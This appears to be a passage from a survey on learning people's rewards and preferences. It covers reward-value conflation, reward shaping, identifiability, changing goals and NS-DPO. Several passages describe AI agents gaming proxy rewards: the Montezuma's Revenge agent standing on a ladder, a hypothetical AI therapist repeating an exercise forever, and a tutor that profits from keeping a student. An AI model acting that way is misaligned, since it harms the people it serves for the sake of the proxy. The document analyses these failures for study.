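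Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. The rest period lasts 100 steps on average, and training and the race take one step each. One round therefore takes 102 steps on average and earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or about 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can achieve.

Suppose the learned reward function, or proxy, is right everywhere except at training, where it assigns 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, going round averages $105/102$, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in training gives 5 per step. An assistant that maximises the proxy will therefore keep her in training forever, where her true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

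Such an error could easily arise because training has a high value. Relative to the resting state, the race has a value of about 99.0 and training about 97.1, since someone in training is one step from the prize. Mixing in just 3% of the value function raises the proxy for training from −1 to about 1.9. Staying in training then looks best, because going round appears to earn about 1.0 a step. A proxy of 5 corresponds to $\beta$ of about 0.06. If a learner stores pure value, staying in training appears to earn 97 a step and going round 1.9. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

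They name two conditions that make an environment this sensitive:

- Some states have high reward, but an agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have high value and an agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Race day meets the first condition and training meets the second. The example from Steinhardt and Evans, with 99 boring days and an important last one, fits the same pattern. Without the first condition, the danger from slight conflation largely disappears. If the rest lasted one step instead of 100, going round would appear to earn 35 a step, and a proxy of 5 for training would do no harm.

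Something like this happened when Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward function to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent could complete the level only once, because that ends the game, but it could stand on the top rung indefinitely, and it stayed there. In the conference version of their paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that a video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it climbs.

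Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until they recover. If the learned reward function gives reward for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A developer would notice this and fix it, but they point out that the system might then settle on some other means.

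How often this happens outside games is unknown. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is too strict for real learned reward functions, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The two conditions are still a useful warning because they describe many of the things people hire help for, such as recovering from an illness, passing an exam or finishing a book.

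### When value in the reward does little harm

Rewards for progress, however, can make learning much faster, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before finding it. Engineers add such rewards on purpose, a practice called reward shaping, so a learned reward function that contains value might simply be well shaped.

Whether shaping is safe depends on the form of the added reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a classic paper about shaping, uses the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the bicycle can gain points indefinitely by going forward and back, since it gains 2 on each step forward and loses only 1 on each step back. The same problem occurred in a real experiment, where an agent on a simulated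 bicycle learned to ride in circles because it got a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential gains a bonus, and it loses that bonus if it returns. With no discounting, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero. The bicycle that goes forward and back gains 3, loses 3 and is left with the penalty for two steps. Adding $F$ to the reward therefore leaves the best policies unchanged. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment.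 Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential as its first estimate of value, so the potential can guide the agent's search without changing its goal.

Conflation is harmful in the three-state task even though the value function is an ideal potential, because the proxy rewards being in a state, while shaping rewards moving into it. With $V^*$ as the potential, moving from rest to training adds a bonus of about 97.1, and moving on to the race adds 2.0 more. Returning to rest subtracts the full 99.0. Staying in training adds no bonus, so each step there still has a reward of −1. The conflated proxy adds some of the 97.1 again at every step and never subtracts it.

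A designer can't easily repair the proxy afterwards. Turning stored value back into reward means subtracting from each state's value the value the person expected to come next, which requires knowing her beliefs.

The form of the learned function matters just as much when people choose by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that assume people choose by partial return when they actually choose by cumulative advantage. Such a learner estimates the advantage function but uses it as reward. If the estimate is exact, the mistake is harmless, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so always taking the best action is still optimal. The exact advantage function is the original reward with ideal shaping. In the three-state task, staying in training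 has an advantage of about −2 and moving on to the race has an advantage of 0, so an agent that maximises advantage goes to the race.

Learned estimates contain errors, however. Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the same estimate in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated preferences. One agent treated the estimate as reward and planned ahead, and the other took the action with the highest estimate in each state. Their performance differed in only 75 runs. The planning agent can go wrong when the best action in some state has an estimate above or below 0. It will never finish the task if it can gain reward by going round a loop, and if every loop loses reward, it will finish as soon as it can, even when continuing would be better. This pattern correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of the 75 runs.

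These errors are hard to avoid because adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves all choices between clips of equal length unchanged. Rewards of −1 and +1 per step therefore fit the same data, even though the agent should finish quickly under the first and never finish under the second. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including in the comparisons some steps after the end of the task, where the reward is known to be 0. This moved the score of the best action closer to 0 in most states. Agents also learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward, as one would expect from shaping.

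Chatbots may largely avoid the problem for a similar reason. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply to the current prompt, without adding up scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues note that this is the right way to use the scores if people's judgements reflect advantage. Adding up the same scores over many turns would bring back the danger of loops. A tutoring system might then get a higher total if it gave a long series of helpful hints than if the student learned the material and left.

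Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that partial return is safe to assume, though their results help explain why it has worked so well in practice. They also show that value in a learned reward function does the most harm when an agent can collect it repeatedly.

### Learning reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose fitting the bootstrapped return model directly. The learner estimates a reward function $r$ and a value function $V$ from the same choices, then discards $V$. Because $V$ accounts for the person's beliefs about the future, the method does not require those beliefs to be correct.

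The argument rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over whole futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she has some picture of how events will continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. By the alignment theorem, if both axioms hold, some pair $(r, V)$ explains all her preferences between clips, and in any pair that does so, $r$ also represents her preferences over whole futures.

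Two clips that end in the same state help show why the theorem holds. The person expects the same things to follow both clips, so $V$ cancels and her choice reveals only the reward within them. Once that reward is known, her choices between clips that end in different states reveal $V$. The runner's assistant could ask her to choose between a month of running and a month of swimming that would leave her equally fit. If she has no preference, she was probably running for the fitness, but if she strongly prefers the running, she probably enjoys it.

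Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the role of beliefs with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One clip shows it stepping to the left edge, with a penalty of 1, and another shows it approaching the treasure, with a penalty of 2. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will probably prefer the second clip. A person who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first. Suppose the grid does not wrap around and the learner has a correct model of it. If the learner uses cumulative advantage and models the person who chose the first clip as knowing the grid's true layout, it can explain her choice only by a large reward at the left edge, and it will send the robot there. If the learner uses bootstrapped return, it gives the left edge a high value and leaves its reward low.

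Marklund and Van Roy tested this in a simulation on a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the value function two, four or eight times larger made learning much slower, because differences in value masked differences in reward. Comparing only clips that ended in the same square restored much of the speed.

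They also worked out what each kind of learner would recover from unlimited data, depending on how people really choose:

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Right reward function | Possibly wrong | Right reward function |
| Cumulative advantage | Right only if people's beliefs are correct | Right only if people's beliefs are correct | Right only if people's beliefs are correct |
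| Bootstrapped return | Possibly wrong | Possibly wrong | Right reward function |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions because it does at least as well as the others in every row. But it fails when people judge the quality of decisions and have mistaken beliefs about what those decisions lead to. The regret results from the delivery game suggest that people may sometimes do this.

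The method also needs many comparisons. It took 15,000 for a world of 25 squares, with simulated people who choose exactly as the learner assumes. People in the kidney study made 60 comparisons in a session, so one person would need 250 sessions to make that many. An error of 0.1 may still be too large. In the three-state task, an error of 0.02 on the same scale is enough to produce the worst policy, even if only the reward for training is wrong. Marklund and colleagues themselves suspect that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

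The axioms also require that nothing in a clip permanently affects the future the person imagines, which excludes choices she expects to change her life for good. She must also be able to see from a clip whether her goals are being met. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, adds that a person may attach reward to things she keeps track of in her own mind, which the learner would first have to discover. Watching what people do gives less information than asking them to compare outcomes, so inferring mistaken beliefs from actions alone requires stronger assumptions ("Telling changed beliefs from changed goals").

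### After the belief has gone

Both functions in the bootstrapped model are fixed, so it assumes that neither the person's wants nor her beliefs change while the learner collects data. But separating wants from beliefs makes a change of belief much easier to handle, because such a change affects only $V$. A learner that has stored a means as an end has nothing to update when the person gives up the belief that made it a means.

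The runner described earlier assigns −1 to the effort of a run and 3 to the later health it brings, so she runs on about 88% of mornings. A learner that conflates reward and value records a reward of +2 for running. Then she reads that running ruins the knees and comes to believe that it does her health no good overall. Running is now worth −1 to her, and she runs on about 27% of mornings. She wants the same things as before, but the learner still uses +2 and predicts that she will run on 88% of mornings. If it fits a single reward function to 200 mornings under the old belief and 20 under the new one, it estimates the reward for running at about +1.55.

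A learner that had recorded the effort as a downside and health as the goal would only need to update its estimate of how running affects her health. The learner that conflated means and ends has no record that health was the goal, so it best explains the missed mornings by inferring that she has become lazier or less consistent, and it may respond with more reminders. If the reminders work, she keeps running for a reason she no longer believes, which is one route to lock-in.

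An assistant can also mistake an end for a mere means. People who take up running for their health often come to love it, and running then becomes an end in itself. An assistant that still treated it as only a means would drop it as soon as the health argument failed. It is therefore worth repeating the question about a month of running and a month of swimming from time to time, because her answer may change over the years.

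## Telling changed beliefs from changed goals

The runner has stayed home five mornings in a row. She may have come to believe that running doesn't improve her health, or she may have stopped caring about her health. Either change would keep her at home, so an assistant that only counts her runs can't distinguish them, no matter how many mornings it observes.

### Five missed mornings

Her score for a run is $-1 + hw$, where 1 is the effort, $h$ is the amount of health she believes a run brings and $w$ is how much she cares about each unit of health. At first $h = 3$ and $w = 1$, so running scores 2 against 0 for staying in, and she runs on 88% of mornings. If she came to believe that running brings no health, $h$ would fall to 0, and if she stopped caring about health, $w$ would fall to 0. Either change would lower the score for running to −1, and she would run on 27% of mornings.

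Suppose the assistant begins by thinking that probably nothing has changed, and that a new belief is somewhat likelier than a new goal.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of staying in on one morning | Chance of five in a row | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 90% | 12% | 0.00002 | 0.1% |
| New belief: running brings no health | 6% | 73% | 0.21 | 60% |
| New goal: health no longer matters | 4% | 73% | 0.21 | 40% |

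After one missed morning, the probability that nothing has changed is still 59%. After five, that possibility is almost ruled out. But the odds between a changed belief and a changed goal are still 60 to 40, the same as in the priors, and another 500 missed mornings would not change them.

The assistant needs to observe a choice where a change in $h$ would affect her behavior differently from a change in $w$. It could offer her a place at the pool on mornings when her only alternative is staying in. Suppose swimming also takes 1 unit of effort and she still believes that it brings 3 units of health. If only her belief about running has changed, she will swim on 88% of these mornings. If she has stopped caring about health, she will swim on 27%. One swim raises the probability that her belief changed from 60% to 83%, and swimming on all of the first three mornings raises it to 98%. If she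 declines all three times, it falls below 1%.

This test works only if her belief about swimming hasn't changed. If whatever she read put her off exercise in general, she will decline the pool and the assistant will wrongly infer a new goal. The assistant can also ask her directly or check what she has read. If half of the people who change their minds about running have recently opened an article about knees, compared with 5% of everyone else, finding such an article in her history raises the probability of a changed belief from 60% to 94%.

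Her goal could also have changed in another way. She may care about health as much as ever but have discovered painting, which makes a morning at home worth 3 instead of 0. Running and swimming are then each worth 1 less than staying in, as before. The assistant could tell the two goals apart by suggesting a swim in the evening, when it is too dark to paint. She would accept 88% of the time if she had discovered painting and 27% of the time if she no longer cared about health. The assistant should keep suggesting exercise in the first case and stop in the second.

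*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a general formula for this kind of inference. Let $g$ be a person's goal, $b_t$ her beliefs at time $t$, $s_t$ the state of the world and $a_t$ her action. Then

$$P(g, b_{0:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \propto \sum_{s_{0:T}} P(g)\,P(s_0)\,P(b_0|s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t|b_{t-1},g)\,P(s_t|s_{t-1},a_t)\,P(b_t|s_t)$$

The observer tries every combination of goal and beliefs and weighs each by how well it predicts the actions. The formula treats the goal as fixed, because it gives a time index to the beliefs but not to the goal. A system using this formula could therefore attribute the runner's change only to her beliefs, the world or chance. To consider a new goal, the designer has to add it as a separate hypothesis, as the table does.

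### What choices can reveal in principle

The calculation was easy because most of the numbers were given. A real learner has to estimate them, and even unlimited data may not be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains unknown for a person who follows a version of the Boltzmann model in which keeping one's choices varied carries a small bonus. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the states at all. The reward function

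$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, with $v$ as its value function. An observer who knows the policy perfectly therefore knows nothing about the value function, and every guess about it gives a different reward function that fits. Counting shows why. If the runner can be fit or unfit, and can run or stay in, there are four rewards to find. Her behaviour supplies two numbers, the probability of running in each state, and two unknowns are left over.

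Cao and colleagues also proved that a second set of observations can remove this ambiguity. If the observer sees an agent act on the same reward function under two discount rates, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, only one reward function fits both sets of observations, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

Suppose the assistant's only data is that the runner runs on 88% of mornings. She might dislike the effort (a score of −1) but value the health benefit (3), or love running for its own sake (2) and not care about health. On smoggy mornings, a run has half the health benefit. In the first case, the total score for running falls to 0.5 and she runs on 62% of those mornings, while in the second she still runs on 88%.

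The two environments have to differ enough for the assistant to detect the gap in behavior. If smog reduced the benefit by only 5%, the first woman would run on 86% of smoggy mornings, and the assistant would need more than 3,000 mornings of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when the equations that determine the reward are nearly redundant, small errors in estimating the policy become large errors in the reward.

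A more serious problem is that the observer has to know what the person believes about the environment. If the runner has not heard about the smog, she will run on 88% of smoggy mornings however much she cares about health, and the assistant will conclude that she simply loves running. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and the equivalent methods in economics, describe the usual solution. Economists assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so they can estimate those probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Making it here also means assuming the answer, since a person with rational expectations never has a false belief about her knees.

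Researchers who know a person's beliefs can infer their goals from their choices, and they can also infer beliefs when they know the goals. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that recovered what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. This was possible because the reward was hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and because the researchers restricted the form the beliefs could take. Inferring both beliefs and goals requires something extra, such as the assumption that the runner's view of swimming has not changed.

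Economists often also assume that one action in each state has a known reward, as in the table, where staying in scores 0. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict wrongly once circumstances change. For example, when the runner takes up painting, a learner that keeps the score for staying in at 0 will record the new hobby as a new dislike of running.

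The results so far assume that the observer knows the rule that leads from rewards to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that if the observer has to learn this rule as well, no amount of behaviour determines a unique pair of rule and reward function. A woman who runs every morning could be a competent planner who wants to be fit, or one who wants to be unfit and always chooses the worst action for her goal. Observing her in more environments does not help, and neither does a reasonable preference for simple explanations. The paper concludes that the observer needs normative assumptions that do not come from the behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for instance that someone who has just burnt her hand did not want to. A designer has to choose them deliberately, and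 the inferred goals will depend on the choice.

### Giving in to temptation

The rule that turns rewards into actions matters most when people act against their own plans. Under exponential discounting, a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Psychologists find that people's choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, where the weight is $1/(1+kt)$ and falls steeply at first. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with $k = 1$. A person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise one step later (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step after that (30). Before she buys, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better, even though her rewards haven't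 changed.

Her behavior then depends on how she plans. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't use the membership, so she never buys it. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals, and under it all three ways of planning lead to the same choices.

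Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that jointly infers what a person wants, what she believes, how strongly she discounts the future, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent. In their example, someone walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. If she sets out for the café but goes into a donut shop on the way, the learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than donuts, because she set out for it, but only moderately more, because she stopped for donuts. If she instead takes a long detour to the café that avoids the donut shop, she may be sophisticated. Alternatively, if the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may have wanted noodles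 and not known it was closed.

In a test with three walks, the person ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café. That is too close to half to show which answer people favour, but it shows that many of them don't simply count visits.

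Participants' explanations depended a good deal on context. When they knew that the walker was well informed and had gone straight to the café twice before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of the donut stop. Without that background, they more often explained it by a false belief or a plain preference, and the learner's ranking was similar. The runner's assistant has months of history, so its situation is closer to the first. But Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard, and people can be wrong about what a stranger wants.

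Skalse and Abate show that a person's behaviour can leave her reward function ambiguous even if the observer knows exactly how she discounts and plans. In nearly any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but a different best policy for an exponential discounter, unless both discount the first step equally. This is a problem because it is often useful for an assistant to know what the person would do if she were more patient.

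For example, two women decide each morning whether to run. For the first, running has a utility of −1 now and 1 at the next step. For the second, the utilities are −4 and 7. With $k = 1$ the later utility counts half, so running scores −0.5 for both, and both run on 38% of mornings. With an exponential discount of 0.9 per step, running would score −0.1 for the first woman and 2.3 for the second. This suggests that the second woman has a good reason to run but keeps failing to act on it, while the first has little reason to run.

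In the evening, one step earlier, the cost has weight 1/2 and the benefit 1/3, so the plan to run is worth −0.17 to the first woman and +0.33 to the second. Only the second is inclined to set the alarm. This difference is enough to tell them apart here because only two numbers are unknown. If the learner allows a separate reward for every state and action, including setting the alarm, the theorem applies again and some ambiguity returns. Skalse and Abate consider one environment at a time, so their result does not establish whether a second environment would help, as it does under exponential discounting.

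The alarm is still a useful sign of whether the goal has changed. Someone who sets it every evening for a morning run and ignores it every morning has probably kept her goal, and may welcome a running partner or a later start. People whose goal has changed usually stop setting the alarm.

### People who are still learning

A beginner's behaviour changes because she is learning what works, even if her goal stays the same. Standard IRL treats her early mistakes as evidence about what she wants.

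Giles and Chan (2020) studied this with simulated people in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. Each learner started with an estimate of zero for the value of every action in every state, updated these estimates after each attempt, and chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. The observer was given the updating rule and used it to calculate, for every possible reward function, the reward the learner would have received after each outcome and how the learner's behaviour would then have changed.

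Their simplest example has two actions. One usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits are swapped. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the action makes no difference to the fruit, so an expert, who knows this, chooses at random and reveals nothing about her taste. A learner doesn't know this, and her first choice is also uninformative, but if she gets a banana and then repeats the action, she probably likes bananas. She reveals the same amount over two attempts for every $\epsilon$, so the expert reveals more than the learner only when the actions are reliable.

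Giles and Chan then built an environment with four possible reward functions that all produce the same expert behaviour. The observer learned nothing about which one was right from watching the expert for 500 attempts, but became practically certain of the right one after watching a learner whose choices were not too noisy. This seems to go beyond the limits that Cao and colleagues proved, but it relies on knowing what the learner expected at the start. The four reward functions differ by shaping, and according to Wiewiora's result, a common type of learner behaves identically whether she receives shaping bonuses or starts with different expectations. An observer who did not know her initial expectations might again be unable to tell the reward functions apart.

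The other tests were less contrived. On a grid of 25 squares with 25 possible reward functions, learners revealed more than experts when choices were noisy, but less when choices were precise. In small random environments, an observer could infer less from one attempt by a learner than from one by an expert, but more from 200 attempts together, because an expert faces the same decision each time while a learner responds to many different experiences.

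When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, it learned very little about the true reward function. On the grid, it began by giving that function a probability of 4%, and after 181 of the learner's attempts the probability was barely higher. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. Early attempts misled the observer most, which supports the usual practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Errors in the details of the assumed learning rule mattered much less. With one intermediate learner, the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the rules it might have assumed.

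These results all come from simulations in which the observer knew how noisy the choices were and had a short list of reward functions to check. The simulations don't test whether people learn in a similar way, and Giles and Chan name experiments with real people as the next step.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the parameters of the learner's successive policies and looks for the reward function that explains each step from one to the next. An observer can't see such parameters in a person, so Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues estimate them from behaviour in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024). They group consecutive attempts into bundles, fit one policy to each bundle, and train a neural network to find rewards that would have moved the learner from each policy to the next. Larger bundles give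 more data per policy but mix attempts from different stages of learning. Anyone deciding how many weeks of a person's choices to pool faces the same tradeoff. The method also assumes that the learner improves by small gradient steps at a known rate, which is much more realistic for software agents than for people.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can be sure of under weaker assumptions. Suppose the observer knows only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then predict her best action almost as well as she finds it, by naming whatever she did last, but can't learn anything else for certain. Someone who runs from the first day and never tries another exercise might find every alternative worthless, or might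 like them all as much as running. If she sprains her ankle, the assistant won't know what her second choice is.

Learners who make Boltzmann-style mistakes reveal more, because how often they choose each inferior option shows how much they like it. If the runner runs on 60% of mornings and swims on 20%, running is worth about 1.1 more to her than swimming (with the noise set to 1). Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her own estimates converge on the truth, the average error from counting her choices this way also shrinks to zero. For tasks with several states, their guarantee covers the value of each action including what follows from it, so the observer still has to separate what she wants for its own sake from what she values as a means to it. They conjecture, but do not prove, similar guarantees for how closely the observer predicts her choice probabilities and how good an action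 it would pick for her.

### Finding out what one likes

People can also be wrong about their own tastes, in which case their beliefs about their reward function change while the function itself stays fixed. *Preference Discovery* reports an online experiment on this with 646 people. The researchers gave each person a hidden value of between 50 and 80 points for each of nine imaginary fruits, and an initial guess of each value that could be wrong by up to 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, people spent a small budget on bread and whatever fruits were on offer, and buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value.

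People reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds. Later they tried fewer new fruits and their choices settled down, although some fruits remained untried. They most often missed fruits that were rare or had a low initial guess, and people with smaller budgets or fewer rounds missed more. The remaining errors were mostly guesses that were too low. Someone who guesses 70 for a fruit worth 60 will buy it and find out, but someone who guesses 60 for a fruit worth 70 will stick with bread and can lose 5 points a unit for the rest of the experiment.

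Stable choices are therefore weak evidence that a person knows what she likes. An assistant that has watched the runner choose running for three years has learned that she prefers running to what she expects swimming to be like. If she tries swimming once and switches, she may have preferred it all along without knowing it.

The experiment shows how people search when they have to discover their tastes, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory, because the researchers supplied the tastes and told people which values were guesses. Real activities may also change people's tastes. A woman who paints for a month and then loves it may have discovered an old taste or acquired a new one by painting. Her choices would look the same either way, and the economists' assumption of a hidden, fixed value rules out the second possibility.

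## Fitting a reward model that changes with time

Suppose people's goals have changed, and a designer has ruled out noise and new beliefs as explanations for their different answers. The old answers are partly out of date, but discarding them all would leave very little data. The designer has four main options. She can discount old answers, so that each one counts for less as it ages, or use a sliding window and fit only the most recent ones. She can try to detect when the change happened and fit only the answers given since. Or she can explicitly model how the reward function changes over time and fit that model to all the answers.

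### Ten periods of answers

A chatbot company collects 100 comparisons in each of ten periods. In the first six periods, 80% of people favour answer A over answer B, but in the last four only 20% do. Pooling all the data gives 56% for A, even though most people now favour B.

Now let each answer's weight shrink by a factor $\gamma = 0.7$ per period. (Here $\gamma$ discounts old data, whereas in the decision model it discounted later rewards.) The last four periods have weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343, or 2.533 in total, and the six older periods together have 0.706. The estimate for A is

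$$\frac{0.2 \times 2.533 + 0.8 \times 0.706}{2.533 + 0.706} \approx 33\%$$

This correctly ranks B first but still understates how strongly people now prefer it. The fitted reward difference is −0.70, about half the true −1.39.

Discounting also makes the estimate noisier, because it relies on fewer answers. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each answer. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 536 equally weighted ones.

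| Method | Estimate for A | Distance from the current 20% | Effective number of answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 56% | 36 points | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| Discount, γ = 0.9 | 48% | 28 | 918 | 1.3 |
| Discount, γ = 0.7 | 33% | 13 | 536 | 1.7 |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 24% | 4 | 299 | 2.3 |
| Discount, γ = 0.3 | 20.5% | 0.5 | 186 | 2.9 |
| Window of six periods | 40% | 20 | 600 | 1.6 |
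| Window of four periods | 20% | 0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Window of two periods | 20% | 0 | 200 | 2.8 |

The third column shows the bias from out-of-date answers, and the last column shows the random error from having too few answers. Forgetting faster reduces the bias and increases the random error. With 100 answers a period, the bias matters much more, and the discount with the smallest combined error is about 0.35. If the data came from one person who gave five answers a period, all the standard errors would be about 4.5 times larger and the best discount would be about 0.5. If nobody's preferences had changed, pooling would be best, and a discount of 0.7 would raise the standard error by about a third for no benefit.

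Discounting suits slow or unpredictable change because the designer doesn't need to know when it happened. However, its estimate always lags behind current preferences and reflects some of the old preference for a long time. A window excludes older data completely, which is better after a sudden change if the window is the right length. Here the ideal window is four periods, but the designer would have to know when people changed to choose it.

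Restarting at a detected change would set that length from the data. The change in the example is easy to detect, since the share for A falls by 60 points between two periods and the standard error of that difference is under 6 points. But if the share fell by 6 points a period for ten periods, no single step would be easy to detect. False alarms are also a problem, because a designer who restarts for no reason may be left with 100 answers and a standard error of 4 points.

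*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes a method of this kind for systems that learn by repeatedly comparing pairs of options. The system first runs an ordinary learning algorithm until it selects a candidate for the best option. It then compares this candidate with each of the other options in turn, keeps the latest results for each pair in a window, and starts learning again if the results in the windows indicate a change. Under the paper's measure, a comparison that includes the best option adds no loss, so the checks add none as long as the candidate is the best option. Small changes are hard to detect, as in the example.

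Many changes don't require a restart. *ANACONDA* (2022) points out that counting every switch in preferences exaggerates the difficulty, since a reversal between two poor options doesn't affect which option is best. It also notes that earlier methods needed to know the amount of change in advance, and aims for a method that doesn't.

Unlike the other three methods, an explicit model of change can reuse old data when an old preference returns. If people like different films in winter and in summer, a system that discounts old data has to relearn their winter tastes every year, while a model with seasons can reuse last winter's answers. However, the designer has to assume something about the pattern of change, and a model with seasons will do badly if tastes changed once and did not change back.

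### Discounting in the training of chatbots

Son and colleagues build discounting into direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. They start from a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward depends on the time $t$ when the person chose:

$$p(a \succ a' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big)$$

The developer wants the reward function at the present time $T$, but all the comparisons come from earlier times, 1 to $T-1$. Son and colleagues treat each old comparison as evidence about the present reward function, and give it less weight the older it is:

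$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,a,a',t)} -\gamma^{\,T-t-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x,a,T) - r(x,a',T)\big)$$

The exponent is 0 for the newest comparisons, so they have full weight. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps.

As in ordinary DPO, the developer can then replace the reward function with the probabilities of the language model $\pi$ itself. This gives the loss for Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO):

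$$\mathcal{L}^{NS}(\pi) = \sum_{(x,a,a',t)} -\gamma^{\,T-t-1} \log \sigma\Big(\tau \log \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{ref}(a|x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a'|x)}{\pi_{ref}(a'|x)}\Big)$$

The developer needs a date for every comparison and multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by a number between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

No method could learn present preferences from old answers if preferences could change without limit, so Son and colleagues assume a limit on total drift. They describe the best policy at each time by a list of $d$ numbers, and require the total distance that this list moves over all $T$ steps to stay below a known constant $B_T$. The drift can happen in one jump or in many small steps. The best discount is $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so older answers lose weight faster when more drift is expected.

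Under these assumptions they prove a bound on regret, here how much less reward the trained policy earns at time $T$ than the best policy would. With $n$ comparisons, the regret is at most of the order of $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as much drift doubles the bound, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. For standard methods with a fixed reward function, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes only four times as many.

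The data also has to accumulate faster than preferences drift. The proof assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per step, so a longer history gives preferences more time to change. If people keep changing at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets worse as the history gets longer. The guarantee is therefore useful for preferences that change a limited amount and then settle. It covers only a simple class of policies, and the developer has to know the drift budget, which nobody measures in practice.

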